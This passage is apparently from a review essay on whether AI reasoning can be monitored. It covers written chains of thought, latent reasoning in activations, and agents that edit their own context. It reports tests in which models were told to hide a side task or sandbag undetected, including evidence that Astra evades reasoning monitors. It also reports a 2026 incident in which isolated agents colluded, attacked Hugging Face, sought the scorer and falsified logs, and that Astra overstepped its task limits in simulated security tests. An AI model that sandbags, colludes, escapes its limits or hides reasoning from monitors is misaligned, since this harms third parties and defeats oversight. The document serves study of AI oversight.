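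OpenAI has tested the argument on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers gave the models a software task and secretly asked them to also solve a maths problem without a monitor noticing. Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. Neither model solved them undetected. Sol failed almost completely on some that it could normally solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text. However, the monitor was specifically looking for irrelevant maths, which made detection easier than it would be in practice.

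The first limit of this argument is that a model can use text to compute even when people can't read it. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which presumably worked well enough for the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra before release and found that it reasons in a more compressed style than earlier models. Its reasoning was still generally understandable, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning.

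The range of tasks that need written steps is also shrinking. UK AISI tested models on competition maths problems without written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% success rate on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra had the same success rate on problems that take 30.9 minutes. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. Even so, newer models may no longer need to write out their reasoning on some tasks where earlier models did.

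A third objection appeared in October 2026. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) asks a monitor to judge whether something in the prompt was among the key factors behind the answer. Its notation helps to show how the text can be necessary and still mislead. Let

$$p_{xt}=P(Y=1\mid X=x,\,T=t)$$

be the chance that the model gives a certain answer, where $X$ records whether the prompt contains the factor and $T$ is the written reasoning.

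Suppose a model has to value a company, and the prompt mentions that the user hopes for a high figure. The model needs pages of calculation to reach any figure, so the text is necessary. But the user's hope leads it to assume fast growth, which it justifies with respectable reasons. Once the text is on the page, the user's hope makes no further difference, so $p_{1t}=p_{0t}$. Every step affects the answer in the way it appears to. A resampling test would correctly identify the growth assumption as decisive, but the reader still can't tell why the model made it.

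According to the paper, its experiments are the first to find monitoring failures where the reasoning is necessary. So the necessity argument gives good reason to expect a difficult calculation or a complicated scheme to appear in the written reasoning, but much less reason to expect a single-step bias to appear there.

### Training pressure on the text

Penalising a model when a monitor flags its written reasoning can remove signs of misconduct from the text without stopping the misconduct. Developers who want to rely on the text therefore have a reason not to score it during training.

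As of September 2026, OpenAI's policy is not to show the chain of thought to the automated graders it uses in reinforcement learning. The Astra system card says only that the company is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. There could still be indirect pressure, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good could change the reasoning too.

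Keeping to such a policy takes some care. OpenAI found that graders had read the chain of thought during some of its earlier models' training, and published an analysis of the consequences. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

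Other developers have made different choices. DeepSeek scored R1's reasoning for both language and safety. The safety reward is riskier for monitoring because it can teach a model not to write down an unsafe thought.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, including several from OpenAI, called reading a model's reasoning text a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents, as Gizmodo recalled when Astra came out. Fortune (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, responded to reports about Astra's internal design by urging OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. He and others who reacted to the reports were less worried about Astra itself than that competitors might follow its example and build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

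### The decrease in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives several causes for this.

Most of the decrease comes from shorter reasoning. Astra often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and it leaves its chain of thought empty or nearly empty more often than Sol does. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in three of its tests. It didn't in two others, including the health test in which Astra's reasoning looked independent of the added information.

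On coding tasks that the models couldn't complete honestly, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra scored higher than Sol when monitors saw only its actions and outputs. Part of that gain was real, because Astra's final answers included more about what had influenced them. In another test, which required both models to conceal something, Astra scored better only because it concealed it less well. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

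Astra can also control its reasoning text much better than earlier models. OpenAI measures this by adding an instruction about the text to an ordinary question, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the models followed the instruction this often:

| Model | Share of chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
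| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra scored 93% and Sol 48% on UK AISI's own test. Both organisations found that control gets harder as the reasoning gets longer. Before Astra, OpenAI had described models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring in a post called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

This kind of control is more a warning sign than a measure of monitorability, since a model that can write in lowercase on request won't necessarily conceal its motives. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of instruction and the kind of monitoring test.

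OpenAI therefore also tested concealment directly by telling both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. Seeing the answers doesn't help much, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. Seeing a model's actions helps a great deal when the misconduct is more visible. In several of OpenAI's sabotage tests, a purpose-built monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught all or nearly all of Astra's attempts.

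These tests instructed the model to misbehave, so they measure what it can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI is more positive about its tendencies. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. But a monitor that relies on Astra's reasoning may miss more if that reasoning reveals less. The effect is probably limited for serious cases such as deleting someone's data, which are visible in the model's actions.

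Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models, and the cause is still unclear. OpenAI is confident that the model's architecture doesn't explain the difference, and it found that control rose along with the ability to do tasks without writing out reasoning. The company says it won't let monitoring decline further beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is looking into alternatives, including monitoring a model's activations.

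### What reasoning records showed about motive

Tests like these use situations that researchers have set up. After a real incident in July 2026, investigators could read the reasoning of agents that nobody had told to misbehave. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on many agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

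Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned from about 1,300 records with complete chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files.

An obvious guess would be that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. The reasoning pointed mainly to something else. The investigators had AI models label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

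| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the program they were testing reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the models had to choose one main reason for each agent's actions, they chose understanding or reaching the scoring program for about 60% of agents, and getting solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

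The agents' circumstances support this reading. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already found a way to generate the answers the test asked for, but they believed that the scorer would also read their records and reject an answer they hadn't earned. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI hadn't switched on this check. Someone who saw only the actions would have had trouble explaining why agents that already had the answers kept going, but the false belief behind it appeared in their written reasoning.

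The records also helped rule out an innocent misunderstanding. Agents often wrote that their actions were not part of the task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server" and that Hugging Face was outside that permission. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another refused on ethical grounds to change or delete Hugging Face's systems, but continued with other parts of the attack. As far as the investigators know, it kept to that limit.

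The figures may be unreliable. Most of the records were extremely long, many of them millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them and had no time to check the labels in detail. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't sure they would have noticed if it had.

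They also couldn't test whether the stated reasons caused the behaviour, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. Nobody could remove the sentence about the scorer, let the model continue, and see whether it still joined. The evidence for the stated motive is how well it fits the agents' messages and actions, and how many agents gave it independently or after reading the same messages.

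A few weeks later UK AISI had the same difficulty with Astra. In simulated security tests, Astra often went beyond what the task allowed, and its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was fake. If Astra overstepped only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the tests would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real system. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping. UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this belief influences Astra's behaviour, and is running further experiments to find out.

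The reasoning in the Hugging Face records was more trustworthy than the rest of the records in one respect. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified entries, but the agents didn't seem interested in altering their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

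Few people can read such records. The investigators worked with the full text on OpenAI's premises, but the company let them quote only thirty extracts of reasoning in their report, and they paraphrased others. Customers normally get summaries, not the raw text. When UK AISI tested Astra through the ordinary developer interface, up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated security tasks.

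## Language models that reason in activations instead of text

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its activations without writing it down. A chain of thought may leave out the real reason for an answer, but people can at least read it. Ordinary language models already do some latent reasoning, and researchers have designed models that do more. These designs have helped small models on some tasks, although in one direct test the latent steps had little effect on the answers. The clearest evidence of latent reasoning comes from ordinary Claude models, where researchers altered an unwritten intermediate step and the answer changed to match.

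### Coconut: a hidden state as the next input

When a standard language model has processed a token, its last layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. The model uses it to score every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and looks up that token's own list of numbers to use as the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, leave out the token. Their method, Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), works as follows:

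1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens the latent phase.
2. The hidden state at that position becomes the next input. The researchers call it a continuous thought.
3. The model processes this input, produces a new hidden state and feeds that back too, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Another marker closes the latent phase, and the model writes its answer in text.

Nobody has examples of good hidden states to train on, so training starts from written solutions. The model first learns to write every step. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, later the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. At stage $k$, the model learns to minimise

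$$-\log p_\theta(s_{k+1},\dots,s_M \mid x,\ \text{thoughts})$$

where $x$ is the question and $s_{k+1}$ to $s_M$ are the steps that are still in text. A thought doesn't have to summarise the step it replaced. Anything that helps the model predict the rest of the solution will do.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a logic test they wrote. ProsQA states which made-up categories belong to which others, and the model has to find a chain of links through a network with many dead ends.

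| Version | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same staged training, with blank "pause" tokens as the thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same staged training, with no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts without staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, Coconut easily beat written reasoning, but so did the versions without continuous thoughts. Gradually removing the text therefore explains nearly all of the gain. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts added about ten points over pause tokens, though written reasoning was still better. Coconut used 8.2 tokens and thoughts per GSM8K problem, about a third of the 25 tokens used by written reasoning.

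Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, much like a search that explores all branches together. To test this, they made the model switch to text after one or two thoughts and recorded the probability of each next category. In one problem, the most probable category after the first thought had a probability of 0.33. After the second, the model gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. This shows that the first thought hadn't fixed the model's choice. It is weaker evidence of a search, because any language model spreads probability over several words before it picks one. Pause tokens also worked about as well on ProsQA, so a model can score highly there without feeding such a mixture back into itself.

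### The recurrent-depth model: repeating a block of layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, add the hidden steps before each token instead of between the question and the answer. Their model, Huginn, has three parts. Two layers, the prelude, convert the input tokens into activations $e$. A recurrent block $R$ of four layers then runs $r$ times, and two final layers, the coda, turn the result into a prediction of the next token:

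$$s_0 = \text{random}, \qquad s_i = R(e,\ s_{i-1}) \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,r$$

The block receives the input again on every loop, so the state can't drift away from the question. With 32 loops, the model's eight layers perform 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer computations.

Training uses next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning. The method doesn't require specially written demonstrations of reasoning, but the researchers chose data with a lot of code and mathematical reasoning, and included examples of instructions with responses. The number of loops varies randomly around an average of 32, so the model learns to work with different amounts of computation. To save memory, the algorithm adjusts the recurrent block using only the last eight loops. Two earlier attempts failed. In one, the hidden states became the same for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the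 state from the previous loop, so 32 loops were no better than one.

The final model has 3.5 billion parameters. On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, its score rose from 0% with one loop to 42% with 32. This exaggerates the benefit of looping, because training rarely prepared the model to stop after one loop. A fairer comparison is with a twin trained on the same data without looping. After 180 billion tokens of training, the twin scored 2% and the looping model 10%. But the looping model used far more computation, so the comparison doesn't show that looping is a better use of computation than a larger network.

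Easier tasks needed fewer loops. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the model came close to its best score with eight loops. Geiping and colleagues also wrote a rule that stops the loop once another round barely changes the model's prediction, so the model doesn't decide for itself when to stop. Under this rule, questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than school mathematics.

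These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, the Qwen model that Ayoub and colleagues used scored 91% on GSM8K with written reasoning. Huginn could also write out its working on these problems, so it was not a pure alternative to reasoning in text.

Looping has its own drawbacks. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop adds another full pass through the block, so the user waits longer for every token. Models also store intermediate results for each layer to use when processing later tokens, and in a standard implementation every loop needs its own store. Too many loops can therefore make a model impractical on devices with little memory. Geiping and colleagues partly solved this by reusing four stores for all the loops, which did not lower the model's score on a conversation test. They also expect latent reasoning to save memory overall, because it avoids very long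 chains of text. Coconut's main drawback arises during training, where $n$ thoughts require $n+1$ passes that must run one after another.

### How much a token and a vector can carry

Huginn has a vocabulary of 65,536 ($2^{16}$) tokens, so each token conveys at most 16 bits. Its hidden state has 5,280 numbers. At the 16-bit precision used in training, these can hold up to 84,480 bits, as much as 5,280 tokens.

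The usable difference must be much smaller, because a network can't distinguish every tiny change in its activations. A standard model can also use the activations of earlier tokens, so text isn't the only link between tokens. The bottleneck applies only to results that have to get from the last layers back to the first.

That bottleneck can also remove small errors, an advantage *Show Your Work* claimed for scratchpads. If a calculation should give 8 and the activations represent something like 7.9, writing "8" removes the error, while passing the activations on keeps it. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the same trade-off: text commits the model to one path but allows precise computation, while latent steps keep several paths open but accumulate noise. This fits the results for Coconut, which did better than written reasoning on the search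 problem and worse on arithmetic.

### Testing whether the hidden steps matter

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Coconut by interfering with its continuous thoughts. They trained four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to reason either in text or with five continuous thoughts.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the models harmful requests and used a probe to classify each request as harmful or safe from the activations. They then changed either the written reasoning or the continuous thoughts just enough for the probe to classify the request as safe, and another language model judged whether the output changed as intended. In a second experiment, they gave each model the reasoning it had produced for a different exam question.

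| Model | Altered text changed the output | Altered thoughts changed the output | Swapped text changed the answer | Swapped thoughts changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9% | 0% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

The swaps are the stronger evidence. Replacing the written reasoning with another question's cut accuracy to between 24% and 43%, while doing the same with continuous thoughts never lowered it by more than 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are mostly placeholders and that the rest of the network works out the answer. They also report that Coconut models relied on shortcuts, such as favouring a multiple-choice option that was correct more often than the others.

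However, the tasks may not have required the models to use their continuous thoughts. The models had learned latent reasoning on ProntoQA, a logic test on which Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 scored 93.8% without any reasoning. The exam questions in the swap test often require recalling a fact, which may not take several steps either. The results therefore show that Coconut training doesn't guarantee that continuous thoughts matter, but they don't rule out that such thoughts can carry reasoning. A swap test on GSM8K would be more informative, because continuous thoughts improved accuracy there.

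Geiping and colleagues tracked how their model's state for each token moved from loop to loop. Many states settled at a fixed point. Others orbited, including the state for the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette. The state for "wrong" in an unsafe question drifted steadily in one direction, which the researchers suggest could help the model count its loops. We can't tell from these patterns, seen in a few examples, what any state means. To find out whether the model uses an orbit for arithmetic, someone would have to disturb the orbit and see whether the answer changed.

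Editing the model's state in an early loop might have no effect even if the model uses its state. The researchers found that a token's state followed a similar path from different random starting points, much as the starting candidate made little difference to Cetin and Celiktutan's robots.

### Internal RL: learning to steer another network

Coconut and Huginn learn from text, without reward. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) use reward to train one network to change the activations of another, a method they call internal RL.

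The experiments used a gridworld and MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the agent controls each joint of a four-legged robot called the ant. In both, the agent must visit coloured locations in a given order while avoiding walls. It receives a single reward, and only if it completes the whole sequence.

Training has three stages:

1. A sequence model learns to predict the next action in records of expert agents. The records don't state the agents' goals. Probes nevertheless found the current goal in the model's activations.
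2. The researchers freeze this model and train a second network, the metacontroller, to steer it. The metacontroller produces a code that determines a change to the activations halfway through the model. During this stage it can see the whole recorded sequence, including what the expert did later.
3. A new policy, which sees only the past, takes over the choice of codes. Reinforcement learning trains this policy and leaves everything else fixed.

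The metacontroller can keep one code for many moves. At each step, a gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 mixes the previous code with a newly proposed one, $\tilde z_t$:

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

A penalty during the second stage limits how much information the codes can carry. The metacontroller learned to keep the gate closed until the expert switched to a new goal, although nobody had labelled those moments. Each code came to represent a behaviour such as "go to blue" and still worked in new layouts.

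The final tasks had longer sequences of goals in new orders. Sampling one move at a time, the pretrained model succeeded about once in a million attempts. With groups of 16, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a success, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from and failed. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments because its policy only had to find the right order of goals. Internal RL failed when the metacontroller had to choose a new code at every step, or when the researchers trained the metacontroller together with the sequence model instead of freezing that model first.

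The codes resemble the letters in Hanna and Corrado's gridworld, which also switched the agent between habits it had already learned. Here the agent discovers the codes itself, and no demonstrator has given these vectors a meaning. An observer can still see from the gate when the agent changes its goal, and can work out what a code does by watching the behaviour that follows. Interpreting the codes this way was manageable with a short list of coloured locations. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest trying the method on language models, but warn that it succeeded in a controlled setting, with tasks built from reusable parts.

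### The workspace inside ordinary Claude models

People aren't aware of how their brains adjust their posture, but they can describe a mental image or a plan to go shopping (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, explains this contrast by proposing that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many specialised processes at once. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

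They searched for activations that the model was ready to put into words, using a method they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the model's final layer, for the current token and later ones:

$$J_\ell = E\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts, which removes effects that depend on a particular context. Multiplying $h_{\ell,t}$ by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's usual output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those that these activations tend to make the model write, now or later.

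At any moment, only about 25 of these token directions were strongly active, and together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers call this part of the activations the J-space. Its contents made sense only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readings were mostly noise, and later ones only matched the next word.

When Opus 4.5 completed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The model wrote only 49. The steps resemble those in a chain of thought, but the model completed them in one pass through its layers.

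### What changed when researchers edited the J-space

To test whether the model used these hidden words, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of two word directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model normally completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" along the way. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

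To test whether another direction for the same concept would have worked just as well, the researchers found the hidden concept with a separate probe, split the probe into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part in 90 prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

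The J-space part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variation but produced most of the effect. This is much stronger evidence of causal dependence than we have for Coconut's continuous thoughts.

Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in its J-space whether it was naming the language or continuing the text. Swapping in "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. So a word can appear in the lens without affecting what the model is doing. The model also broke lines of text at the right width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters, but a count appeared in the lens only when the model had to report it or reason with it.

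The researchers also suppressed the ten most active word directions at every token across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on the two-step questions dropped almost to zero, but performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice exam questions barely changed. On GSM8K, suppression did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that written steps hold results the model would otherwise have to keep in its J-space.

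### What the authors and commentators conclude

Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude has several functions of a global workspace, including holding information that it can report, keep in mind on request and reason with. They don't claim that it has the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, concludes that the work shows neither subjective experience nor its absence.

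Anthropic invited outside comments, which include a replication of some of the findings on an open model by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer the view of two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. They call the finding a landmark and think the J-space meets their criterion of making information globally available. They also point to several differences from the brain:

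- In people, information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way. The original draft didn't show this in Claude. A later experiment blended the inputs for two country names, and from the start of the workspace layers the activations settled sharply on one of them. The neuroscientists see this as a step towards full evidence.
- Twenty-five active words is a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. Many of the words are related, though, and further analysis suggested about six separate ideas in total.
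- Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself by circulating between regions. A standard language model has almost nothing like this within a single pass.

Dehaene and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. The J-space holds what a model is ready to put into words, so it may have some of the same gaps as the model's statements.

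### Latent reasoning in frontier models

Frontier models reason latently in the broad sense. GPT-6 Astra can solve some competition problems without writing any reasoning, and the arithmetic example shows Opus 4.5 taking several hidden steps.

Among the purpose-built designs, Coconut began with GPT-2, and Geiping and colleagues call their model a proof of concept. Outsiders usually can't check the design of a leading model. Press reports about Astra's internal design have raised concern, but the model still writes a chain of thought. We can't tell from this evidence whether Astra or any other frontier model repeats layers or feeds hidden states back in place of text.

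### The argument over giving up readable text

The main objection to latent reasoning is that it removes the record of a model's reasoning that is easiest to read. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), a paper on detecting misaligned reasoning in models like Coconut, notes that these models' thoughts have no inherent meaning as text. Reading text takes no special tools, and text remains available after the model is gone. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could still read the agents' reasoning after OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of them. If the agents had reasoned in activations, OpenAI would have had to save the activations in advance. A million tokens of text take up about 2 megabytes, while a single layer's activations for those tokens take up about 10.6 gigabytes in a model of Huginn's width.

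The opposing argument is that text can mislead, while researchers can read and alter activations directly. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues' lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Suppressing those words sometimes led the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". A monitor that read only the output could have missed these signs.

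I find the objection more convincing for now, because the best tools for reading activations depend on a model that still works largely in words. The Jacobian lens identifies concepts by how they affect the words a model writes, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Coconut's training rewards a hidden state for helping to predict later steps, whether or not it corresponds to any word. Hao and colleagues could decode some of their model's first thoughts into intermediate results of a calculation, but a model that reasoned this way for longer, with no written steps to learn from, might develop thoughts that are harder for the lens to detect. Developers could also make these tools unreliable by training a model to produce harmless-looking readings, as they can with written reasoning.

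A model can reason in both text and activations. Huginn can write out its steps and also loop before every token, and Claude depends less on its J-space when it writes out its reasoning. But a model that can do more between tokens needs to write down less of its reasoning.

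## Agents that learn to edit their own context

A language model can use only the text in its context, which includes its instructions, its own reasoning and the results of its searches or commands. An ordinary chain of thought adds to that text. Some agents also learn to delete parts of it or rewrite them as notes, so that they can keep working on tasks that produce more text than they can read at once. The notes are often short enough for a person to read easily. But once an agent has deleted the evidence behind a note, nobody can check the note without a separate record of that evidence.

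### Why an agent has to choose what to keep

Every model has a limit on the length of its context, which was 272,000 tokens for GPT-5. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) found in *Recursive Language Models* that GPT-5's performance fell as its input got longer, well before it reached this limit, and fell sooner on harder tasks. Long contexts also take a lot of computation. A standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the context's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

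The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model writes a summary and the program drops most of the earlier text. Chu (2026) notes in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex do this automatically. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested how much information this can lose by putting 2,000 facts about drugs into Claude's context, compressing them into a summary about a thirty-seventh as long, and asking about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly and reported that it no longer had the information for the other 60%, so it gave no wrong answers in this small test.

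Repeated compaction loses more detail. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes "summarization drift", in which generic statements gradually replace specific details. If each summary kept 80% of the details, about 51% would remain after three summaries.

Writing a note and deleting a search result are both thought actions because they change only the workspace. Like the cart with its one bit of memory, an agent that can no longer see an old search result may need its notes no matter how long it trains.

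Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that reward alone can teach such actions reliably. Taking notes or tidying a workspace leads to reward only later, through other actions, so an agent may have to discover good habits by chance. They propose a second principle alongside reward but have not yet developed it fully. Agents trained to edit their own context provide a practical test of whether reward alone is enough.

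### MEM1: rewriting the notes at every turn

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that writes an "internal state" at each turn, mixing reasoning with facts worth keeping, and then either searches or answers. After a search, the agent combines the old state and the new result into a new state, and the program deletes all older text except the instructions and the original question. The agent chooses what to carry forward, but not whether or when the older text is deleted.

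The reward depended only on the task, for example on whether the answers were correct, and not on whether the note was short or accurate. Zhou and colleagues joined several questions into one task to make memory necessary. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of questions and tested it on up to 16 at once.

On tasks with 16 questions, MEM1 answered an average of 1.97 correctly, compared with 0.57 for a general-purpose model that had twice as many parameters and kept its full history. That is a 3.5-fold improvement, but still only 12% of the questions. The agents had at most 20 turns, which left little more than one search per question. MEM1's context peaked at about 1,040 tokens, compared with 3,840 for the larger model, and it took 8.7 seconds per task instead of 29.7. On tasks with two questions, the larger model was slightly more accurate and about a second faster, so constant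 rewriting was worthwhile only on longer tasks.

Forced deletion worked much worse without the training. A similar 7-billion-parameter model with the same instructions and deletions answered 0.40 of the 16 questions on average. So rewarding an agent only for the task can teach it to keep useful notes, at least when the program leaves it nothing else to rely on. The trained agent kept separate notes for each question, and when it got stuck on one, it recorded this and moved to another. Deletion could also make the agent lose track of how long it had been working, so the researchers added the number of remaining turns to each search result.

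### MemAct: choosing what to delete and when

In Zhang, Shu and colleagues' *Memory as Action* (2025), the agent, called MemAct, decides when to edit. Each record in its context consists of an action and its result, and has its own identifier. The agent can call an operation with a set of identifiers $I$ and a new note $c$. If $H_t$ is the list of records before the edit, the context afterwards is

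$$H_{t+1} = \{z_i \in H_t : \mathrm{id}_i \notin I\} \oplus c$$

which means that the program removes the chosen records and adds the note at the end. The note gets an identifier too, so the agent can delete it later.

Leading models were bad at editing their context without training. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 often ignored the editing operation, called it repeatedly, or lost track of the task after an edit. The researchers therefore had DeepSeek-V3.1 produce examples, with a reminder to edit once the context passed 8,000 tokens and strict orders to do so after 16,000. They kept 930 successful runs, removed the reminders, and trained their model on them before reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for success, −0.1 for exceeding 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps, and 0 otherwise.

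Reinforcement learning used tasks with at most three questions. The table shows how versions with 14 billion parameters performed on tasks with two and eight questions.

| Agent | Two questions | Eight questions | Average tokens processed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training, no editing | 62.5% | 39.3% | 193,000 |
| Edits every five turns | 67.2% | 51.6% | 70,000 |
| Chooses when to edit (MemAct) | 66.0% | 54.3% | 82,000 |

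Editing helped a great deal on the longer tasks. Choosing when to edit helped much less, and on the shorter tasks the fixed schedule did slightly better and used less compute. Each level had only 200 tasks, so chance could explain some of these small differences. Still, MemAct seemed to time its edits sensibly. It tended to remove about two records while still researching a question and about six after finishing one.

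### Training on a history that has changed

Reinforcement learning for ordinary reasoning assumes that a response is one growing text, which isn't true when an agent edits its context. Suppose an agent reads a page at step 3, deletes it at step 10 and writes a search query at step 12. The agent chose the query without the page in its context. If the algorithm computes the query's probability with the page still included, the update will be based on a context the agent didn't have when it wrote the query.

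MEM1's training uses a mask that lets each token draw only on text that was in the context when the model generated that token. Zhang, Shu and colleagues argue that masks can't fully remove the influence of deleted text, because the model processed the remaining text while the deleted text was still visible, and the activations for the remaining text therefore retain information about it. Their objection seems to apply to MEM1, although that agent still learned well.

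Their own method, dynamic context policy optimization, rebuilds the contexts instead:

1. It cuts the run after each edit, so a run with three edits gives four segments.
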